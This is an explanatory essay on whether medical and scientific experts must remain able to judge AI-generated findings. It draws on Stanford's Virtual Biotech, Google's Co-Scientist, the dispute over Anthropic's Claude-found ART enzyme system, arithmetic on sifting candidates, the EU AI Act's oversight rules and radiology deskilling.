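# Do AI-generated medical advances still need human experts to judge them?

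## How medical findings are made and judged, and what AI now does

A medical finding is a claim about disease or treatment that has enough evidence behind it for doctors to act on. It might be that a certain protein drives a cancer, or that a drug lowers the risk of stroke. Most such claims begin as guesses, and most of the guesses turn out to be wrong. A guess must go through a long series of tests before it reaches patients, and at each one somebody has to judge whether it should go further. In the past few years, AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude) have begun to produce these guesses in large numbers. They propose drug targets, new uses for old drugs and explanations of how diseases spread. Researchers disagree about whether people with medical and scientific training must still be able to judge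 these proposals, and the answer depends largely on the kind of judgment involved.

### From idea to bedside

A candidate is a treatment, drug target or explanation that someone has proposed but nobody has yet shown to be right. It usually starts with one researcher or a small team, and their colleagues judge it first. If it needs money, a funder's panel of scientists ranks it against other applications; inside a drug company, a committee ranks it against other proposals for the company's budget. Much of the early evidence comes from existing data, such as genetic databases, hospital records and old trial results. Statisticians matter most at this point, because a search through thousands of genes will turn up a few that correlate with a disease by chance.

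The next step is validation, which means testing the candidate experimentally. In the laboratory, scientists put a drug on cells in a dish, or on organoids (small clumps of tissue that behave somewhat like an organ), and measure its effects at different doses. If they submit the results to a journal, its editor and a few outside specialists judge whether the conclusions follow from the data. In animals, toxicologists look for organ damage and work out a safe first dose for people. An animal ethics committee enforces the rules for this work.

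Before researchers give the drug to people, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the laboratory and animal results, and an ethics board weighs the risk to volunteers. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, by far the most expensive step, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment. An independent committee usually monitors the results of a large trial as they accumulate and can advise stopping early. More than 90% of experimental compounds fail in clinical trials, according to de Miguel (2026), in *AACR 2026*, even though many experts had judged each one promising enough to test.

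After phase 3, the regulator's own physicians, statisticians and chemists review the company's data and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Approval allows doctors to use the drug but doesn't require anyone to. Specialist societies write guidelines on who should get it, insurers or health services decide whether to pay for it, and doctors and patients decide whether to use it in each case.

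AI already has a part in the later steps. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that *TrialGPT*, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, judged whether a patient met a given entry criterion with 87.3% accuracy in a manual check of 1,015 cases. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) describes software for a "virtual tumor board" that brings together human and AI assessments of one patient's cancer.

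AI has sped up the beginning of the path more than the rest. AACR's *Eye on AI* reports that the start-up FutureHouse estimated its system Robin cut the work needed to reach an experiment-ready idea from more than 300 hours to less than two. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new drug target for a lung disease and reached human trials within 30 months, about a third of the usual time according to *AI agents in clinical practice*. The company treated its first phase 3 patient in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

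### Four tasks that "evaluating" covers

Evaluating AI's proposals can mean any of four tasks, and someone good at one may be poor at another.

Sifting means choosing, before the decisive test, which candidates deserve money, laboratory time or patients. The outcome is uncertain, so even someone who sifts well will choose many candidates that fail. Sifting also takes local knowledge. John Pak, a scientist at the research institute Biohub, tested molecules that a team of AI agents had designed. He told The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) that the agents do not know what equipment his laboratory has or what interests its staff. The bench scientists therefore chose among the agents' recommendations.

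Checking whether a claim is correct means going back over existing evidence to see whether the cited papers exist, the numbers support the conclusion, and the experiment works a second time. The amount of checking needed is growing. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference, and by early 2026 it was one in 277, according to a study led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University and summarised in Marshall's *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (2026). In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Google's Co-Scientist project, points out that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, and that catching it can take a scientist with deep expertise.

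A correct claim may still be trivial or already known. Judging whether it is new and important requires knowing what others have tried, including failures that were never published, and having some sense of what the field needs. People can easily confuse one task with another without noticing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that when an AI system produces an idea that is ready to test experimentally, people can mistake it for a discovery.

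The decision to use a treatment depends partly on value judgments that experiments can't settle, such as how much nausea a particular patient would accept for two more months of life. Regulators, guideline panels, doctors and patients all make some of these judgments, with different stakes.

### Stanford's Virtual Biotech

James Zou's group at Stanford University built the Virtual Biotech, a collection of AI agents arranged like the departments of a drug company. An agent is a language model with a goal, tools such as databases and code, and freedom to plan its own steps. Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) described the system in a February preprint, *The Virtual Biotech*, and *Science* published the work in September. A "Chief Scientific Officer" agent agrees on the question with the human user, hands parts of it to specialist agents and assembles their answers. The project's web page,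 Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, also describes a reviewer agent that assesses methods and claims and prompts further analysis where evidence is incomplete.

In its largest job, more than 37,000 agents helped work through 55,984 clinical trials, recording how the trials had ended and linking each drug to data about the gene it acts on. Vazquez (2026) reports in *Científicos informáticos crean una compañía farmacéutica virtual* that this took less than a week. According to the preprint, drugs aimed at genes active in only a few kinds of cell, rather than almost everywhere, were 40% more likely to go from phase 1 to phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach the market, and they had 32% lower rates of adverse events.

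The percentages are relative. If one drug in ten normally reached the market, 48% more would mean about one in seven. The analysis also looks back at trials that companies had chosen to run, and drugs with cell-specific targets may differ from the others in other ways that help them succeed. The pattern could be very useful for screening drugs, but it cannot show that any single drug will succeed. The agents also examined an abandoned trial of the drug vixarelimab in ulcerative colitis and suggested that its results were disappointing because the body may have other signalling routes that do the job of the one the drug blocks.

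The example that drew most attention is B7-H3, a protein found in lung cancers. The agents' analysis showed high levels of it in fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells near the tumour that appear to suppress immune cells and so help the tumour evade them. The agents proposed targeting B7-H3 with an antibody–drug conjugate, an antibody that carries chemotherapy to cells bearing a chosen protein. Vazquez reports that the agents used only information from before January 2025, that a company independently chose the same strategy in August 2025, and that the company's drug later received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which can speed up review. The Stanford Daily names the company as Merck.

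This is weaker evidence of originality than it sounds. Several companies had already tested conjugates against B7-H3 in patients. *B7-H3 (CD276)*, a review of the protein as a drug target, lists a completed phase 1 trial of one that included people with lung cancer, and *B7-H3-mediated immune regulation in cancer* describes Daiichi Sankyo's ifinatamab deruxtecan, now in trials for small-cell lung cancer. Merck had bought a share in that drug in October 2023. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues mentions "differentiation opportunities", which implies there were already competitors. A lung cancer specialist would probably have found the proposal sound but not very new, though the argument about fibroblasts was perhaps fresher. It is useful for an AI system to produce a sound proposal in days, but recognizing that this one was not very new requires knowing the field, and the press accounts mostly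 did not mention it.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

In Google's Co-Scientist, built on Gemini, one agent generates hypotheses, others criticise and rewrite them, and a ranking agent compares them in simulated debates. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, and the system applies lessons from the wins and losses in the next round. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising the longer the system ran. Because the system awards these ratings itself, the rise shows that it increasingly produces hypotheses it rates highly, but doesn't establish whether they are true. The best-known attempt to check that came from microbiology.

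José Penadés, at Imperial College London, studies stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They live as parasites on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head packed with DNA and a tail that latches on to particular bacteria. A cf-PICI can build its own head but has no tail, yet *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* (O'Hare) reports that cf-PICIs turn up in more than 200 bacterial species. Penadés's team spent years working out how they get in. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how cf-PICIs take tails from phages of other species. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so taking a different tail lets a cf-PICI enter a new host.

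Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist before the answer was public. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Tiago Dias da Costa, Penadés's colleague at Imperial and co-author of the study, gave the system a research question, an introduction and a list of references; the result was still secret because of a pending patent. Within two days the system returned five explanations ranked by priority, with the team's own first. Google DeepMind relates that Penadés first thought someone had got into his computer, and that he wrote to Google to ask.

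However, the team's own earlier paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), had already reported part of the answer, which was that cf-PICIs need only a phage's tail. The remaining step was to infer that they could take tails from quite different phages, not just from phages in the same cell, and the researchers themselves had been slow to make it. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons that she was not surprised to see an AI combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

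Combining scattered results is a large part of what scientists do, so this is still an achievement. The team had already done the experiments, so everyone could see that the top answer was right. A laboratory without those experiments would have received five plausible explanations and a ranking, and would then have had to test them. Knowing where to start might have saved it years, if it trusted the ranking. The lower-ranked answers also had some value. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) assessed all five in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* and found that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

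Google's team also tested Co-Scientist on questions with no known answer. One test, on liver fibrosis, compared its picks with an expert's. In another, Gottweis and colleagues had it search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked hypotheses for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five drugs for the laboratory. Three suppressed leukaemia cells in a dish. One of these, binimetinib, worked at very low doses, but an earlier phase 2 trial had found that it did little for heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had returned. Co-Scientist proposed it for newly diagnosed patients instead, and it may or may not work better for them.

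In a further round the researchers asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. They tested three, and one, KIRA6, did well, halving the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar. Cells without leukaemia needed 180 nanomolar, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues present as promising. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm cells without leukaemia before it harmed those lines. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest that KIRA6 may suit only certain subtypes. They also caution that a good result in cells does not guarantee one in patients, because a drug may not reach the tumour, may damage other tissue, or may meet resistance that cell tests don't reproduce.

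### The arithmetic of sifting

Going from 30 hypotheses to five drugs is sifting, and machines now do some of it before any person looks. Anthropic ran 950 Claude agents for 21 hours over a collection of more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. As the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026) describes, they narrowed the field to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20, and human scientists did all the laboratory work. How well a sift of this sort serves the laboratory depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of all candidates that are true, *s* the share of the true ones that the sifter passes, and *f* the share of the false ones that the sifter passes by mistake. Then

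share of passed candidates that are true = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numerator counts the true candidates that pass, and the denominator counts all the candidates that pass. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which 2% are true, and a sifter passes 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Then 16 of the 20 true candidates pass, and so do 98 of the 980 false ones. The laboratory receives 114 candidates, and only 14% of them are true, even though the sifter judged about 90% of the original 1,000 correctly.

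Halving *f* to 5% leaves 65 candidates, including the same 16 true ones, and raises the share that are true to 25%. Raising *s* to 100% instead would add four true candidates and raise the share only to 17%. When true candidates are rare, most of the candidates that reach the laboratory are false, so rejecting more of the false ones does the most to raise the share.

Now give the laboratory room for 50 tests, and let it draw them at random from whatever passes.

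| Candidates | *p* | *s* | *f* | Passed | True among them | True ones in 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 10% | 114 | 16 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 5% | 65 | 16 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 80% | 10% | 1,140 | 160 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 10% | 1,035 | 40 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 0.1% | 50 | 40 | 40 |

With ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the laboratory still finds only seven true ones, while about 153 other true ones wait in a queue of more than a thousand. If the extra candidates are worse on average, which is likely when ideas take almost no effort to produce, the laboratory finds fewer than before. More candidates could help if the sifter were much stricter, as in the last row. It would reject four in five true candidates but pass only one in a thousand false ones, an *f* a hundred times lower than in the first row. True candidates would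 then fill 40 of the 50 places.

Sifting also takes experts' time. At half an hour per candidate, one expert would need about three months of full-time reading to get through 1,000 candidates, and well over two years for 10,000. An expert who must read that fast will probably not keep *f* at 10%. And Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities where they run experiments.

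The same formula applies at each later step, with the share of true candidates from one step as the *p* of the next. If cell tests pass 90% of the true candidates and 20% of the false, the 114 become about 34, of which 42% are true. "True" has to mean the same thing at every step. Three of the five drugs that the leukaemia specialists chose were active in cells, but nobody knows how many of the three would help a patient, so the result doesn't show how well the specialists pick drugs that work in patients. It doesn't give *s* or *f* either, because measuring those would also require testing the hypotheses that the specialists set aside.

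### Three views

People disagree about who or what should keep *f* low. Some think medical and scientific experts must remain able to judge AI's proposals for themselves, since otherwise no one would notice when the AI's judgement goes wrong. Others expect experts to move into new specialisms, such as auditing the AI systems, while machines largely take over the judging of individual proposals. A third group thinks clinical trials can settle the matter without expert opinion, because a well-run trial shows whether a treatment works whatever anyone believed beforehand.

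## The case that people must stay able to judge what AI proposes

The view that experts must remain able to judge AI's proposals has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an expert must approve every finding before anyone acts on it. In the weak form, society must keep enough people who can judge such findings, even if they never see most of them. A drug company whose AI systems produced ten times as many candidates would need ten times as many hours of expert reading under the strong form, while under the weak form it would need some good judges who get enough practice to stay good, and it could choose where to use them.

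Four arguments, based on plausibility, independence, purpose and accountability, support the view that people must stay able to judge what AI proposes. They have different premises, and most support only the weak claim. A dispute over an enzyme in the autumn of 2026 is a useful first example because biologists had to judge an AI system's finding in public and within days.

### The enzyme dispute

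On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from a biology group it had formed that spring. Its 950 Claude agents, searching through reverse transcriptases, had found an odd stretch of DNA in a jumbo phage, a virus that infects bacteria and has an unusually large genome. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic explain the reason for the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary software for searching DNA databases looks for features specified in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody expected. A human expert reading the sequences might notice them, but the databases hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. The team wanted to know whether a language model could notice such oddities.

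*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists gave Claude one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, one agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. From about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, they produced 19 reports for people to read. The odd DNA turned up on a side path, when an agent reading the sequence next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the copies, checked whether any known system looked similar, and searched for earlier papers before writing up the find.

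After that, people directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria show that, a quarter of an hour into an infection, up to 8% of the viral RNA came from the repeats, which suggests that they serve a function for the virus.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with having "autonomously discovered" a system the company named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It compares the system's layout to that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to the announcement, only a handful of other systems have the same set of features, and all of them are programmable and can cut, copy or paste DNA. Anthropic acknowledged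 that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, but thought Claude was the first to notice the repeats and a partner gene beside them.

Biologists soon objected. Nobody knows what ART does, and Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active, so the system so far resembles CRISPR only in layout. Lucas Harrington, a biologist, wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Researchers in Osaka described its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and nobody turned the system into a programmable DNA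 cutter until 2012.

The objection that drew the most attention came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, who said his team had already found the pattern. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described it in unpublished doctoral work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), citing a New York Times article, reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems."

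Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude and acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

The reply about published work doesn't contradict Mestre's account, because he hadn't published. The question about training is harder for outsiders to settle. Yoon and colleagues point to session transcripts in which the agent finds the repeats by reading the DNA, but a transcript can't show what a model learned in training. But the repeats were in a public database, and a model that can count them didn't need Mestre's notes. Claude could easily have found them independently, though only Anthropic has the records that would prove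 it.

### What the critics contributed

The critics did mainly one of the four tasks of judging, which was to decide whether a claim was new and important. They did not dispute that the repeats exist. If Claude did find the repeats independently, Mestre's account is good evidence that the observation was correct, because another team had made it too. Nobody had to decide whether to use ART, since it has no use yet. The agents had already done the first sifting by cutting 200,000 clusters to 19 reports, and Anthropic's scientists had then chosen what to take into the laboratory. MIT Technology Review accepted that this narrowing was legitimate scientific work but would not call it a discovery.

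A language model could have made some of these criticisms. Any good one could have pointed out that the function was unknown, because the preprint states this. A model could probably have made Harrington's point too, since the history of CRISPR is in textbooks. But somebody would have had to ask for criticism, and a company announcing its first result has little reason to publish it.

Mestre's objection is different because his findings were not in the literature. The agent's search correctly turned up nothing, and a more capable model would have found nothing either. Claude's most obvious source for them would have been his team's conversations with it, which Anthropic says it did not use. Most human experts couldn't have made the objection either, because it took someone who had spent years on the same enzymes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR at MIT and the Broad Institute, reviewed the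 preprint and called its finding "genuinely intriguing".

This favours the weak claim. No outside expert had to approve the finding before the announcement, and people who knew the field put it in perspective within a week. That was soon enough for an enzyme with no known use, but it might be too late for a treatment that doctors had already started to prescribe.

### Plausibility

Readers have long used the quality of writing as a rough guide to the quality of the work. Someone who doesn't understand a subject tends to misuse its terms and leave out controls that a specialist would expect. A language model has learned from competent writing on almost every medical subject, so its false findings can read about as well as its true ones. If so, readers can't tell which are true from the text alone. They need other information, such as the raw data, how a particular test misleads, or what happened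 when a colleague tried the same thing and failed.

Good writing stops helping readers pick out true findings if a language model makes true and false ones read equally well. Suppose 2% of proposed findings are true and a reader passes any that read like competent work. If 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones read that way, about 6% of those that pass are true. If a language model writes them all up and 95% read that way whether they are true or false, only 2% of those that pass are true, the same share as before the reader checked.

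The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a person must have the outside knowledge. A simple program can check whether a cited paper exists, and a cell test will show whether a drug slows leukaemia cells, however persuasively the idea was described. Good writing may also mislead experts, and if it does, having an expert review a proposal would mostly raise confidence in it rather than catch its errors.

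The argument is much stronger where no quick test exists. The Virtual Biotech's agents suggested that vixarelimab had disappointed in ulcerative colitis because the body has other signalling pathways. That explanation might take years to test. Until then, a company deciding whether to drop that line of research has to rely on the agents' text, the existing data and what its own staff know about the gut. Plausibility therefore supports the weak claim, especially for explanations and expensive decisions, but it doesn't support requiring an expert's approval for a candidate that a laboratory can test in a week.

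### Independence

A second opinion helps only if the second judge makes different mistakes from the first. In Anthropic's enzyme search, the agent that did each task and the agent that reviewed it ran on the same model. The reviewer could catch a slip such as a miscounted repeat, because slips vary from one attempt to the next. It would be much less likely to catch an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge, since it had the same gap. Models from different companies differ more, but they learn from much of the same text, and the overlap may grow as they learn from one another's output. Even a modest overlap in errors can remove much of the benefit of a second check.

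The argument has three premises: a checker needs to make different errors from the system it checks, AI systems share many of their errors with each other, and people's errors differ from those of AI systems. The third premise has some support, because experts learned part of what they know from patients, failed experiments and each other. But it is the least secure, because experts also share mistakes. Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until the 1980s, when two Australian researchers showed that a bacterium was a common cause. A model trained on the medical literature will have learned many of the profession's mistakes along with its knowledge, and doctors who get their summaries of that literature from an AI system will come to share more of its mistakes.

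Software can also provide an independent check. In a post for Anthropic, Laura Luebbert describes asking several AI research agents to retrieve virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when her team gave them gget virus, a purpose-built retrieval tool. This ordinary software removed errors that better models had not, and nobody had to approve each sequence. Still, Luebbert's team could measure the agents' errors only because it could tell which sequences they should have returned.

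This suggests that experts could examine a random sample of findings instead of approving every one. Suppose a shared error affects 5% of a system's findings. An expert who examines 60 of them, picked at random, has a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), whether the system has produced a thousand findings or a million. For the same chance of seeing an error that affects 0.5%, the expert would need to examine about 600. The calculation assumes that the expert recognizes the error on sight, which is the ability that people must keep under the weak claim.

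Random checks of this kind show what a system tends to get wrong, but they don't protect a patient whose case was not in the sample. Independent protection for every patient requires a separate check in every case, though that check could be a laboratory test instead of an expert's review.

### Purpose

Anthropic's agents chose most of their own tasks, but the scientists chose to study reverse transcriptases, partly because these enzymes already underlie tools for work ranging from routine laboratory tasks to genome engineering. In doing so, they judged that a new one would be worth having. Medicine involves many such judgments, about which diseases to work on, what would count as an advance, and how much harm is acceptable in return for a benefit.

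A blood thinner might prevent five strokes and cause two serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it. Trials can measure those effects, but they can't establish whether the benefit is worth the harm, because that depends on how people feel about strokes, bleeds and daily pills. An AI system might predict quite accurately what most patients would choose. Proponents argue that a prediction still isn't consent, and that the people who will live with the result should choose.

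The main weakness of that reasoning as an argument for expertise is that it supports giving authority to people in general, not to experts in particular. A cardiologist can tell a patient how likely a bleed is and how bad it might be, but is no better able than the patient to decide whether avoiding a stroke is worth that risk. An AI system that interviewed ten thousand patients might find out what they value better than a committee of professors would.

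Patients still need experts to make an informed choice. A patient weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed relies on someone to get the numbers right and to notice if the trial left out people like that patient. Experts can also see when a goal is badly set. A system might be told to find drugs that shrink tumours, but patients mostly want to live longer and feel well, and shrinkage doesn't always bring either. An oncologist who has seen patients' tumours shrink on scans without the patients living any longer will probably ask for a different target.

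None of this has to happen for every finding, since a funder can set a goal once and let an AI system pursue it for months. In research, then, purpose supports the weak claim. In treatment it supports something close to the strong claim, because each patient's agreement matters every time. But it is the patient who gives approval, and the expert's role is to explain what the patient is agreeing to.

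### Accountability

When a treatment does harm, the patient or the family can ask who chose it and why. They may seek compensation, or complain to a body that can take away a doctor's licence. An AI system has no licence to lose and no money to pay compensation, so a person or an organisation must answer for the decision. Blaming people for decisions they had no means of judging would be unfair and would not make anyone safer, so those who answer for medical decisions must be able to judge them.

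Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

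These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. For uses that the Act lists individually, including the triage of emergency patients, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside safety certification, including many medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

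Even then, the Act will not require a person to approve each output of a medical system, but it will require that someone be able to step in. It comes closest to requiring approval of each output in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, in most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act mostly doesn't cover drug discovery, because systems built solely for scientific research are exempt and proposing drug targets is not on its list of high-risk uses.

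On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026). He added that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions to put them into practice. His warning about personhood matters here because an obvious way around the accountability argument is to make the AI system itself legally answerable. A hospital or manufacturer might then blame a program that has nothing to lose. But "oversight", in the Pope's remarks as in the Act, is a looser requirement than approval, since a senior doctor can oversee a ward without approving every dose.

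The weakest premise is that people can answer only for what they can judge, since medicine already holds people and organisations responsible for things they can't. A family doctor prescribes drugs without having read the trial data, and a hospital may have to pay when a scanner fails even though nobody on the ward could have found the fault. Similarly, the organisation that chose an AI system, tested it and insured against its mistakes can be accountable for it. Putting a doctor's name on each decision may even make matters worse. A doctor who has to sign 200 recommendations a day will probably sign most of them without much thought, and will then take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

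Of the four arguments, this one best supports the strong claim, but only for decisions about individual patients, and only where the person signing has the time, information and skill to refuse. A wrong drug target in a laboratory wastes money but doesn't injure a patient. Someone needs to answer to patients once a company proposes to give the drug to people, and ethics boards and regulators already have to approve that step. Their approval protects patients only while their members can tell when to refuse, and that skill may fade if machines do the work through which people used to learn it.

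## The case that medical expertise will move to new specialisms

Some people expect AI to take over much of the judging of medical findings, while doctors and scientists become expert in other things. Doctors have already lost some skills to machines in this way, and nobody wants those skills back. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, learned as a trainee to count white blood cells under a microscope. Machines now do the counting, and he remarks in *AI Eroding Cognitive Skills in Doctors* (2025) that nobody asks whether doctors have become worse at it.

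This argument treats a profession as a bundle of tasks. When machines take over some of them, the remaining tasks become more valuable because they now limit how much gets done. New tasks also appear, such as checking that the machines work, and training changes to suit. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, applies this to radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Herpfer argues that they will spend more time on this other work if AI reads the scans and drafts the reports.

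Whether such a profession grows or shrinks depends on demand as well as technology. If radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and AI halves that, each can handle about 43% more patients (1 ÷ 0.7). If the number of patients stays the same, hospitals need 30% fewer radiologists. But complex imaging in the UK has grown by 5.9% a year over the past five years, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. At that rate, about six years of growth would use up the whole saving.

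The work that remains could also be duller. In 1974 the American writer Harry Braverman argued that employers use machines to separate planning from execution, which leaves a few people with the interesting decisions and most with simpler, lower-paid work. A doctor who spent the day signing reports written by AI would fit his description. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay for a radiology journal's blog, Kay Wu calls that future a narrow vision of the job.

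### Earlier aids to doctors

*Cognitive Aids, Artificial Intelligence, and Deskilling in Medicine* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) traces doctors' worry about losing skills to instruments back more than a century. It finds that every major aid to doctors' thinking set off the same debate, according to OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, which mentions the stethoscope, the calculator and the electronic health record.

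The thermometer is a medical aid that turned out well. According to Scientific American's *Why Doctors Reject Tools That Make Their Jobs Easier*, the first thermometers were a foot long, took twenty minutes to give a reading and existed only in academic hospitals. Almost anyone can now take a temperature, but people still need doctors to work out what is causing a fever.

Machines count white blood cells more precisely than people do. A person counting by hand usually classifies about 100 cells. If 5% of a patient's white cells are eosinophils, a type that often rises in allergies, chance alone can put the count anywhere from 1 to 10. A machine that classifies 10,000 cells will usually give a figure between 4.6% and 5.4%. Doctors on the wards gave up counting cells by hand, but laboratory staff still examine blood under a microscope when the machine can't classify some of the cells. Fewer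 people now have the skill, and they use it on the difficult samples, which largely fits the argument that expertise will move to new specialisms.

However, the long-standing worry about declining clinical skills may sometimes have been justified. In 2005 the American physician Herbert Fred coined the word "hyposkillia" for a lack of clinical skills. *Hyposkillia*, a doctor's essay on the idea, attributes this lack to the habit of ordering scans and blood tests instead of questioning and examining the patient properly. *Chest auscultation* (2026) reports that doctors had become worse at listening to hearts and lungs even before stethoscopes with built-in AI arrived.

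AI also differs from most of the earlier aids. When hospitals adopted CT and MRI scanners, radiologists learned to read cross-sectional images and relied less on some of the skills that ordinary X-rays had required. Wu points out that the scanners gave radiologists more to interpret, whereas AI can do some of the interpreting. The *NEJM AI* analysis likewise concludes that more is at stake with AI because of its scale and speed.

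### Radiology after ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 he clarified that he had meant only image analysis, and said that radiologists would work with AI.

In the same year, the doctors Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol made a different forecast in the medical journal *JAMA*. They wrote that radiologists could avoid being replaced by computers only if they let computers take over some of their work. Under their proposal, summarised in *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'*, radiologists would hand simple tasks to AI, such as screening CT scans for lung cancer, and concentrate on what the images mean for the patient. They would also merge with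 pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue and blood. AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?* explains that Jha and Topol saw pathology as a model because it had already automated some of its routine work.

Radiologists are still in demand. Herpfer says that the number practising in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open jobs in May 2026. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. That figure comes from only about 177 radiologists (Radiology Business, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*), but a separate survey in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* found a 6.6% rise.

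Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American hospitals offered 1,478 training posts in radiology in 2026, 5% more than the year before. The number of applicants for diagnostic radiology, the main branch, was 14% below its 2023 peak, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*, though hospitals still filled nearly all the posts. Fear of AI may have put some students off, but the figures don't include students' reasons.

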